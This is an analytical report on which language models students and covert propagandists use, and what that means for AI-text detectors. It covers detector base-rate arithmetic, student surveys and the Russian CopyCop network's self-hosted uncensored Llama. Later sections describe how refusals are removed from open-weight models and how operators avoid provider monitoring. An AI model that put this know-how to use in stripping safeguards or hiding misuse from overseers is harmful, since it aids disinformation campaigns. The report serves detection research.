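# Proprietary and Open-Weight Language Models in Academic Cheating and Online Misinformation, and What the Difference Means for Detectors

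## The argument, and the distinctions it depends on

Large language models write text by choosing one likely word after another. A detector is a program that estimates whether such a model wrote a given passage. Teachers run detectors on coursework, and people who look for covert propaganda run them on news sites and social-media posts. Research on detection often treats these as one job. For example, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) cites both academic integrity and disinformation as reasons for building detectors, without distinguishing between the models that cheaters and propagandists might use.

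The developer of a proprietary (or closed) model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, keeps its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. Others can use the model only through the developer's own service or a partner's. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Llama, DeepSeek or Mistral, publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. A common argument is that students who cheat use proprietary models on a company's servers, while people who spread disinformation run open-weight models on their own. If so, a detector built and tested for one group might fail on the other. Pudasaini and Lillis (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found that detectors with high accuracy on a benchmark can still fail substantially when the subject matter or the generator (the model that produced the text) changes.

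### Two sets of incentives

A student with an essay due wants a capable model with a recent knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The student also benefits from tool access, which lets the model search the web or read an uploaded file while it answers. Hosted chatbots offer all this in a browser. Running a model at home takes more work, even for enthusiasts. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves, records complaints about a steep learning curve and weaker general abilities. Hardware is another obstacle. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) estimates that Qwen-8B, a fairly small model, needs about 8 GB of memory just to load.

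The student gives up some privacy in exchange for these advantages, but the loss matters little here. The student has to deceive the marker, and a request for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War looks to the chatbot company like any other request for help with writing.

A covert propagandist has more to fear from the company that runs the model, which can log requests, refuse them or close the account. A request for two hundred posts by invented voters is incriminating in itself. Running an open-weight model privately avoids this oversight. It also lets the operator use an uncensored model, one altered so that it no longer refuses what its developer trained it to refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, and noted that compressed versions run on consumer hardware. The supposed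 drawback is lower quality. According to *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to spread and resist disinformation, malicious actors must often make do with uncensored models that are outdated and weak on current affairs.

Detection papers usually assert one half of this argument in passing, because they need an assumption to choose their test texts. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) write that in cases of academic misconduct one can safely assume that most students use "one of the dozen or so widely-available LLMs". A detector can then check a short list of candidates, whereas online, they say, the defender realistically knows nothing about the model that generated the text. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, generated most of their test essays with two models. They chose GPT-4o-mini because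 it then powered the free version of ChatGPT, the chatbot most used by students, and Llama because it is widely accessible in German academia. Llama is open-weight, so the second choice fits poorly with the claim that students cheat with proprietary models.

On propaganda, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, assume an attacker who can run models of 1 to 10 billion parameters locally. They argue that once such models are public, monitoring inputs and outputs can no longer prevent misuse. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise treats the open release of weights as making malicious activity hard to track.

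These assumptions about motive are reasonable, but none of these papers set out to record who uses which models. The pairing of students with closed models and propagandists with open ones is an inference that only evidence of actual use can test. Propagandists may also have reasons to choose closed models. A propagandist writing for a foreign audience needs fluent prose in that audience's language, and the forum members in *Open AI in the Wild* cited open models' weak multilingual ability as a reason to prefer proprietary ones. Some operators may accept the risk of being watched in exchange for better text.

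### Open or closed, and who runs the model

The argument also conflates whether the weights are public with who operates the computer that runs the model. In hosted use, a company operates the computer and can log, refuse or block requests. In self-hosted use, the user controls the hardware and no model provider sees the requests. Together, these distinctions give four combinations, and students and propagandists can be found in most of them.

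*Closed weights, hosted.* A student can paste an essay question into ChatGPT. A propagandist can also use OpenAI's service, both to prompt a model and to fine-tune it. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the role of a reasonably sophisticated influence campaign and fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's online interface, training it further on real tweets.

An open-weight model can be hosted, which means that a company runs it and users send it requests. DeepSeek's weights are public, but a student who uses the DeepSeek app never handles them, and the company that runs the app can see the requests just as OpenAI can. Teachers already look for such cases, and *AIDetection* (Buschmann, 2025) presents a tool for educators that searches essays for traces of DeepSeek and Llama as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A propagandist who pays a cloud service to run Llama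 is in the same position as the student. The cloud service did not develop the model, and its rules may be looser than the developer's, but it can still keep records and cut off a customer.

*Open weights, self-hosted.* In the standard argument, a propagandist runs a downloaded model on an office machine. A school could do the same. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) recommends open-weight models to educators partly because they can run on local servers or on each student's own device, so the data never leaves it. Rented hardware mostly belongs in this category too. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on Google Colab, which rents out computing power by subscription. The provider knows the customer's account but supplies only the computer, not the model.

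*Closed weights, self-hosted.* Ordinary users cannot host a closed model themselves, because the developer keeps the weights. But a propagandist can cheaply become a developer by fine-tuning an open one. Fine-tuning cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and $26 per model, and they assume that a real attacker would keep the result private. An altered Llama kept private is a closed model to everyone outside the operation. People trying to detect its output can obtain the original Llama but not the version that generated the posts.

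Users who want to escape observation need to control where the model is hosted, and open weights on somebody else's server do not give them that control. Users who want to escape refusals mostly need the weights, because they can then train the refusals out, although a host may add filters of its own. Open weights do not remove refusals by themselves. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested a range of models with requests for disinformation, and older Llama models and Gemma-2-27B, all of them open-weight, set off the most safety filters. But developers who release the weights can no longer stop users from removing the refusals. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, acknowledges that its developers could not rely on trained refusals alone in an open release.

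Whether a model is open or closed is also a poor guide to the text it produces. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared how often five open-weight and five closed models invented references. The averages were nearly the same, 41.3% and 42.3%, while the closed models alone ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. Invented references are only one trait, and detectors use others, but the result is a reason not to treat "open" and "closed" as two styles of writing.

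### Misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

The propaganda half of the argument is about people who have something to hide from a model provider, but much false or machine-written material online comes from people who don't. In this report, misinformation means false content, whatever the intent. Other definitions vary on intent. The 150 academics in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined misinformation as false and misleading information but disagreed on whether intent matters. Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, reserves the word for false content that people spread without meaning to mislead. Disinformation here means the deliberate part of misinformation. The European Commission's definition, which Pamment adopts, is verifiably false content that someone creates and spreads for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may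 cause public harm.

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift public opinion by deceptive means. It need not contain any false statements. Pamment gives the example of a genuine leak released at a well-chosen moment. Dawkins and colleagues study astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, in which each post may express a legitimate opinion but the campaign falsely suggests that many separate people hold it. Fact-checkers have nothing to correct in such a campaign, which is a large part of the case for detecting machine authorship instead.

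NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls a site a content farm if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-produced material without significant human oversight. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 of these sites, with 300 to 500 more appearing each month. Some spread propaganda, but others exist to earn advertising money, and a hosted model would not refuse to write recipes or celebrity news for them. The argument for self-hosting therefore applies far better to covert influence operations than to online misinformation in general.

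### Academic dishonesty and permitted help

Whether a student's use of a language model counts as cheating depends on the rules of the course. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from England's exams regulator, describes the problem as learners submitting, as their own work, material that does not reflect their own knowledge, skills or understanding. It also says that some qualifications may assess the use of AI, in which case access to it can be necessary. Academic dishonesty in this sense means using a model beyond what the assessment allows and presenting the result as one's own work.

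Gehring and Paaßen make this concrete with a scale of eight levels. The first three are an essay that the student wrote alone, one in which a model corrected the grammar and style, and one that a model rewrote while keeping the content. The next three are essays that a model generated from the student's summary, from the summary plus the task, and from the task alone. The last two are generated essays that a second model has rewritten or that a paraphrasing program has disguised. An institution's policy is a boundary on this scale. Most universities permit slight help and forbid handing over the whole task, so the boundary usually falls in the middle, among texts that are partly the student's work and partly the model's.

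A detector's score cannot show whether AI generated a whole paragraph or cleaned up a student's draft, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky. Research has also not settled what detectors should look for. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text" in the literature, and most of the definitions in use are broad enough to include paraphrase and translation. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which concerns academic publishing, adds that benchmarks rarely specify the institutional setting or the consequence of an error.

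### What a detector reports

A detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like a model's work. Trained detectors learn from examples labelled as human-written or machine-written, while zero-shot detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a text as machine-written.

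A detector's score is not the probability that a model wrote the text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) looked for the threshold that best separated human from machine writing in each of six genres. The best threshold for Pangram, a commercial detector, was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on novels.

Two rates describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. In symbols, with *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold:

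- true positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | a model wrote the text)
- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | a person wrote the text)

Raising the threshold protects human writers but lets more machine text through. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and report how much machine text the detector still catches. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues allow at most 5% false positives. Jabarian and Imas propose that each institution set its own cap, and test caps as low as 0.5%.

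A teacher or moderator can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from the true and false positive rates alone. That also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts checked. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 student essays, 20% of them machine-written, and 10,000 social-media posts, 1% of them machine-written. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

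| | Essays (base rate 20%) | Posts (base rate 1%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine-written texts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 90 |
| Human-written texts | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False flags | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96% | 48% |

The same detector at the same threshold is nearly always right when it flags an essay, but wrong slightly more than half the time when it flags a post. For a base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates above.

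True base rates are hard to find because people usually estimate them with detectors. UTS (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite, using three detectors, classed about half of a sample of English-language articles as mostly AI-generated, a figure that includes any errors the detectors made. *Beyond speculation* (2025) also used detectors, on collections of real disinformation, and found that the share of machine-written text had grown since the release of ChatGPT.

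The choice of model affects the true positive rate in this calculation. In practice, as *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out, the user of a detector must set the threshold in advance, regardless of which model wrote the texts. If the posts in the example came from an unfamiliar generator and the detector caught only 50 of the 100, it would still wrongly flag 99 human posts, and only about a third of its flags would be correct. A new generator doesn't change the false positive rate, because that rate is measured on human texts. Moving from essays to tweets can change both rates, because the human writing is different too.

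## Which models students use, and why

How well a detector works on coursework depends partly on which models students use. The clearest figures are for American teenagers. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025, in which 64% said they used chatbots. Those users then answered yes or no to whether they ever used each of six chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2025). Of all the teenagers surveyed, 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Microsoft's Copilot, 9% Character.ai and 3% Claude.

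All six are hosted services, so the figures fit the claim that students let a company run the model. They fit the claim about closed weights less well, because Meta's assistant ran at the time on Llama, whose weights Meta published. About a fifth of American teenagers were therefore using an open-weight model. Pew did not ask about DeepSeek or about models on the teenager's own computer. Because the survey's wording was "ever use", someone who tried Gemini once also counts the same as someone who opens it every day.

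Other surveys report which types of product students use. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 68% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, 41% used reading or writing assistants such as Grammarly, and 31% used research tools such as Perplexity. A detector, however, has to recognise the model behind the product. A survey can show which companies' products students use, but not which versions of the models, because companies replace the models behind their chatbots several times a year and often switch free users to a smaller one when they reach a limit.

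There is less evidence on which products university students use. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 which AI tools their universities provided. ChatGPT was by far the most common answer, followed by Copilot, and a few students named their universities' in-house language models. The choice of sample can change the results a great deal. In the *Penn CBC GenAI Student Survey*, 87% of 119 students at an event for AI builders reported that their peers used Claude, which only 3% of the teenagers in Pew's survey used.

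### Ordinary use and admitted cheating

Most students who use AI for their studies do not report doing anything their teachers would punish. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, while 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Estimates of overall use also vary. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier College Board research in which 84% of American high-school students reported using AI for schoolwork.

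Stephenson and Armstrong gave students a list of ways to use AI for assessed work and asked which they had "ever" done. They found that 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts, 49% had used one to summarise an article and 25% had generated text that they edited before using it. Another 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. But 15% of the same students considered this acceptable, and some courses now require AI, so the 12% can't be read as the share who cheated.

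Three other surveys asked comparable questions. Dartmouth (2026) polled a national sample of 1,003 American college students in September 2026. *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1,032 students in China for the newspaper *China Youth Daily*. The largest, which Igor Chirikov and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2026, covered more than 95,000 students at 20 research universities. Kapoor interviewed Chirikov about it for the University of California.

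| Survey | Broad use | The answer closest to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong (UK) | 94% have used AI to help with assessed work | 12% have put AI text directly into assessed work |
| Dartmouth (US) | 61% use AI to explain difficult concepts | 8% copy and paste AI text with little editing |
| 刘 and colleagues (China) | 98.6% have used AI in their studies | 1.7% use complete AI text almost unchanged |
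| Chirikov, in Kapoor (US) | About two-thirds use generative AI | At least 9% of those users have used it to cheat |

Some of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The British students ticked anything they had ever done, while the Chinese students chose the one description that best fitted their habits, so a Chinese student who had pasted an essay once would probably have chosen a milder description. A further 9.6% of the Chinese students made small changes to AI text and then used it. Only the *Science* study asked about cheating as such, and respondents could report it only if they recognised that what they had done was against the rules.

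Students also have reasons to understate their AI use. In the Dartmouth survey, 8% admitted to pasting AI text, but 50% thought their peers did it. The Hechinger Report describes a similar gap at the University of Chicago, where 60% of 338 undergraduates reported using AI and 90% believed the average student did. The researchers suspect that students are ashamed to admit it, but say students may also overestimate their peers' use because chatbots are so visible on campus. *Underreporting of AI use*, the paper on the Chicago survey, notes that self-reported estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting.

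A list experiment can estimate how many students cheat without asking any of them to admit it. Researchers show half the respondents a list of harmless activities and the other half the same list with cheating added, then ask everyone only how many of the items apply to them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who cheated. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. The estimate was nearly three times the share who admitted cheating when asked directly, according to *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, a newsletter article on the study. The data are from May 2023, when most students had had access to chatbots for only a few months.

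*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) also found that an explicit ban at one selective American college reduced the share of students who said they would use AI by 39 percentage points. Some of those students would presumably obey the ban, and others would stop admitting that they use AI.

Underreporting distorts estimates of how many students cheat more than it distorts estimates of which products they use, because a teenager has little reason to hide a preference for Gemini. But a student who runs a model at home to avoid notice is also unlikely to tell a pollster about it. None of these surveys breaks down admitted cheating by product, so the belief that cheaters use the same chatbots as everyone else is based on general usage and on students' incentives.

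### What the companies' own data add

Companies can count messages without relying on users to report their use honestly. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* reported that over one-third of Americans aged 18 to 24 used ChatGPT in early 2025, and that more than a quarter of their messages were about learning, tutoring and schoolwork. A later analysis by OpenAI and Harvard economists, quoted in National Review, found that about 10% of all ChatGPT messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. About two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text rather than for new text.

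These figures measure the content of requests. A company can see that someone wants an essay on Keynes, but not whether the course allows AI help. OpenAI also warns in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer data leave out its education products and so understate educational use. Students who switch from a personal account to one their university pays for no longer appear in such data.

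Anthropic's study of Claude has a different problem: its sample leans heavily towards computer science students and covers a chatbot most students do not use. The Decoder reports that the company began with a million conversations from users with university email addresses and kept 574,740 academic ones from an 18-day period. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users, although they are only 5.4% of American students. Anthropic sorted the conversations by whether the student wanted a solution or a piece of content, and whether the student asked for it outright or worked towards it with Claude. Each of the four combinations, including outright requests for content, accounted for 23% to 29% of conversations.

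### Why hosted assistants suit coursework

The most common reasons students gave for using AI in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey were improving the quality of their work (47%), saving time (45%) and getting instant support (38%). A local model can offer some of these benefits, but a hosted one needs no setup.

ChatGPT and its main rivals also have free versions, and OpenAI and Google have both given students their paid plans for limited periods. In the British survey, 38% of students reported that their university provided AI tools, up from 9% two years earlier, and only 17% named cost as a deterrent. Chirikov worries that poorer students will be left with weaker free tools, but those tools still cost less than a laptop with enough memory to run a good model.

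The difference in quality depends on which open-weight model the student could run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Few students would notice a gap that small in an essay. But the best open-weight models do not fit on a laptop. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly

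memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model of 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB when compressed to four bits each. A laptop with 16 GB of memory, some of which the operating system uses, can hold perhaps 20 billion parameters at the same compression. A student can therefore use a near-frontier open-weight model only on somebody else's server.

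The models that do fit are much weaker, but even a small model can produce a passable 1,500 words on a standard topic, because its training data contain many discussions of that topic. It does worse when the assignment requires accurate references, long readings or several steps of reasoning.

Hosted assistants also come with tools such as file upload and code execution. File upload lets a student hand over the assignment sheet, marking criteria and lecture slides together. 刘 and colleagues describe a literature student in Xi'an who gave an AI her slides for a course on aesthetics and got back the main points of each chapter and answers to memorise for the exam. Code execution lets an assistant run a program and correct it before the student sees it. Another student in the article put AI-written code in an assignment and found that its results did not match his measured data at all. An assistant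 that could run the code on his data might have caught the error.

Agents can operate a browser, so one with a student's login can open a course website, read a quiz, fill in the answers and post in the discussion forum. Students who want to do no work at all have a strong incentive to use agents, which are easiest to get from a hosted service because it supplies the model and the browser controls together. It is unclear how many students use agents this way, and Stephenson and Armstrong's list of uses had no option for it.

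### One assignment, with and without search

Suppose that in November 2026 a sociology student has to write a critical assessment of the *Science* study on AI and cheating, a real paper published that May.

A hosted assistant with web search looks up the study, opens several pages about it and writes from what they contain. It can find Kapoor's interview, which gives the sample size and the main results, and *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (O'Brien, 2026), which questions whether research on such a fast-moving subject stays relevant. The resulting essay can report that at least 9% of AI users cheated, object that the data are from spring 2024, and link to both pages. It may still contain mistakes, such as presenting the 9% as a share of all the students surveyed. AI users were about two-thirds of the respondents, so the figure comes to about 6% of the whole sample.

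Now suppose the student uses a model with 8 billion parameters on a laptop, without search. Its knowledge cutoff is in 2025, so its training data contain nothing about the study. The model may respond that it has no information about the study, which leaves the student without an essay. It may produce a general discussion of AI and cheating that leaves out the study's methods. Or it may make up a sample, results and a reference, and present them in confident prose. The student hasn't read the study and can't tell which parts are false, but a marker who has read it will see the problem at once.

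The hosted assistant succeeds in this example because it can search. A closed model without search would do little better. Its training data also ends before its release, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that open-weight and closed models invented references at nearly the same average rate.

Local models can now search the web too. Free programs for running them can send a query to a search engine and paste the pages it returns into the model's prompt. With this setup, the laptop model would also find the study, and its old cutoff would matter much less. However, the student would have to configure the search, and long web pages would use more of the laptop's memory. The small model would also be more likely to choose poor search terms or to confuse a share of AI users with a share of all students. A recent cutoff is therefore a weaker reason to choose a hosted model than it used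 to be, but the student still gets a stronger model and a search tool that works without setup.

Hosted services don't guarantee current or correct answers either. In the Chinese survey, 57% of students had encountered wrong or outdated answers while studying with AI. The questionnaire combined errors and outdated knowledge in a single option, so the share of problems that came from old training data is unknown.

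### What a student would gain by self-hosting

A student with an essay to write has little reason to worry about refusals or the company's records. Hosted assistants seldom refuse to write essays, since these requests look like any other request for writing help. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 28% of students reported using AI to produce a first draft and 14% to create entire texts. That would be difficult if the popular chatbots routinely refused. Some products have a study mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, but the student can switch it off.

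The company keeps a record of the request, but the teacher does not normally see it when marking. Students seem to understand that the greater risk is an accusation from their institution. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked what made them less likely to use AI, 42% chose the fear that their institution would accuse them of cheating, and 18% chose poor protection of their data. Self-hosting helps protect their data but does almost nothing to prevent an accusation, because the teacher or the teacher's detector checks the same submitted essay wherever the model ran. A local model could help if the detector recognised its prose poorly, but few students can test that, and tools that rewrite AI text to look human are easier to use.

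Some students will run models at home out of curiosity, for privacy, or because they study computer science and already have the hardware. The surveys contain no evidence that many students do this, but none of them was designed to measure it.

### Open-weight models in hosted apps

The evidence that students rely on hosted services is much stronger than the evidence that they rely on closed models. Surveys rarely identify students who use open-weight models through hosted apps such as DeepSeek's, because the questions refer only to "AI tools" or offer a short list of mostly American brands.

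The share very probably differs between countries. In the United States, Meta AI alone reached 20% of teenagers in late 2025, though Pew did not ask which of them used it for homework. Gehring and Paaßen observed that Llama is widely accessible in German academia. Some of the in-house models that British students named may also be built on open weights, since a university can adapt a published model far more cheaply than it can train its own.

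The pattern of students using mostly proprietary models is most likely to break down in China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and the companies behind several of the leading Chinese assistants, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, publish the weights of many of their models. Other popular apps there, such as ByteDance's Doubao, run on closed models. The *China Youth Daily* survey found almost universal use but did not break it down by app, so the share of students using open-weight models can't be determined from it. A detector tested only on essays from GPT and Gemini would cover most of what an American school is likely to receive, but it could cover none of the main models used at a Chinese university, even though students there use hosted chatbots for much the same reasons.

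## Which models influence operations use, and why

Covert propagandists, unlike students, can't be surveyed about which models they use. The evidence comes instead from investigators who find traces of a model on websites and servers, and from AI companies that catch operators among their own customers. Investigators found that one large Russian network very likely runs uncensored Llama models on its own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have caught many operations using ChatGPT and Claude, including some that Anthropic traces to governments.

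### Why an operator would self-host

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that covert operations cannot reliably depend on somebody else's infrastructure. A provider that notices the operation can disrupt it, and may learn what the operators want and whom they are targeting. Olejnik therefore expects operators who value deniability and persistence to prefer small open-weight models, even if large hosted ones perform better. Olejnik defines small models as those with up to 30 billion parameters. High-end consumer hardware can run them, and the paper's tests suggest that they can maintain an assigned political persona.

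The provider's records are probably a bigger threat to operators than its bans. An operator who loses an account can open another, but the company keeps the old prompts, which can identify the people behind the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian operators who hid behind VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. If they had run a model on their own server, those conversations would have stayed private.

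Self-hosting also avoids regional restrictions. Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, and OpenAI blocks access to its models from Russia, so operators in either country have to hide their location. A downloaded model works anywhere. It also stays the same, whereas companies can withdraw hosted models when they choose. Olejnik mentions the removal of a preview version of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. An operator who has spent months adjusting prompts to one model has a reason to want a permanent copy.

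An operator who has the weights can also train the model on any material, including state propaganda. OpenAI sells fine-tuning too, but the customer has to give OpenAI the training data, and OpenAI can refuse the job.

Money is a weaker reason than it may seem. One network of fake news sites that Anthropic exposed published at least 8,913 articles. Suppose that each took 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to read the source and write the new version, and that the provider charged $15 per million tokens. The whole run would have cost

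8,913 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $267

which is less than the price of a graphics card that runs a mid-sized model well. Local generation saves real money only for operators who produce text on a far larger scale, or who already own the hardware.

### From ChatGPT to uncensored models

In 2023 ChatGPT was the natural choice for automating propaganda. Running a model locally took technical expertise and expensive graphics processors, and the open-weight models of the time wrote noticeably worse. Some operators published whatever ChatGPT returned, including its refusals. That year, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts, partly through posts containing the phrase "as an AI language model". NewsGuard identified its first AI content farms through similar error messages.

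Leaked refusals are strong evidence that a language model wrote a post, but they give a skewed sample of operations. They come from operators who don't check what they publish. An operator running the same botnet with an uncensored model could also leave far fewer of them, because the model seldom refuses.

Local models have since become much easier to use, because free programs now download and run compressed versions with little setup. Removing a model's safeguards has become easier too. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quotes Noam Schwartz, the head of an AI security company, who said that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist and now takes only an internet connection and a $400 laptop. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, but Hugging Face's listings also show that the supply of these models has grown, from about 600 "abliterated" (uncensored)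 models in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026.

Abliteration means editing the weights that lead a model to refuse. People also uncensor a model by training it further on examples of compliance, or by merging it with a model that somebody has already altered. No developer seems to have found a reliable defence. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could remove the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models they tested.

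Operators don't need to do any of this themselves, because they can download the result. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which users download a model's files. They belonged to 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads.

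These figures describe the supply of uncensored models better than their use. The search terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some models made for writing fiction. Many repositories contain repackaged copies of the same model, and one account had 1,593 of them. This may be why 10a Labs, which counted only originals, found fewer than half as many. One person may also download the same model repeatedly, so downloads are not a count of users. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as the whole collection.

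Sokhansanj then tested whether the modified models were more compliant by giving 50 prompts to 20 of them and to 5 unmodified models. The prompts included requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulation. GPT-5 judged the replies, and its judgements of compliance matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, so an operator does not need a large machine to avoid refusals. The test measured only compliance, so a model that complies with a request for election disinformation may still write it badly.

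Few companies offer uncensored models as a service. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers, only 1 of its 529 models was uncensored. An operator who wants one will therefore usually have to run it on a private or rented machine.

People are also changing which models they alter. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6% of the main uncensored families before March 2025 and 32.1% afterwards. If operators download whatever is popular, more of them will be using altered Chinese models, regardless of which country they work for.

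### CopyCop's own servers

The best-documented case of self-hosting is CopyCop, a Russian network also called Storm-1516. Recorded Future's Insikt Group assessed in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the network's websites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

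CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany around its February election, and 35 posed as American outlets. Others impersonated political movements in Canada and Armenia, or belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The network had not used those three languages before, and adding a language takes little extra work with a language model.

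Most of the AI text on these sites is filler. A model rewrites articles from real news outlets, often with a pro-Russian slant, so that a site looks like a working newspaper when the operators need it to carry an invented story. Only 6 of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only rewritten news. The damaging inventions, such as deepfake videos, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, probably come from the Center's staff and sometimes from Dougan. A detector that flagged every AI-written article on these sites would mostly find rewritten news.

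Insikt Group has several kinds of evidence that CopyCop runs its own model. In January 2025 Dougan told a roundtable in Moscow that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He also mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and admitted asking the state news agency TASS for articles for fine-tuning Western models. In March a website linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program often used to chat with models on one's own server. In June he told French television that the network did not rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had separately reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers.

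Dougan may have wanted to advertise the project, so these statements would be weak evidence on their own. But the login page and the script support them, and Insikt Group's judgment that self-hosting is "very likely" seems fair.

The evidence for a particular model is weaker. In February 2025, one of the fake American sites published an article that included the model's note about its instructions, which gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Models often get their own cutoffs wrong, so Insikt Group looked for a near match. It chose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama with a cutoff of March 2023, and named that model's two most popular uncensored variants, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi-Uncensored, as the likely candidates. Insikt Group at one point calls the base model Llama 3.1, but March 2023 is the cutoff Meta gives for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and both variants have Llama 3 in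 their names. An operator could also have used a less popular variant or a privately trained one, so the evidence supports "an uncensored Llama 3 model" much better than it supports either candidate.

It is unclear which models CopyCop used earlier. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, weeks before Insikt Group first documented the network in May, so the AI articles from before April must have come from another model. Insikt Group contrasts self-hosting with "relying on Western AI service providers" but does not name a previous model. The Washington Post article that Recorded Future cites on the GRU's role dates from October 2024, which suggests the network was running its own servers within about six months of Llama 3's release. CopyCop may have left a hosted service such as ChatGPT to escape its controls, but the evidence does not establish this.

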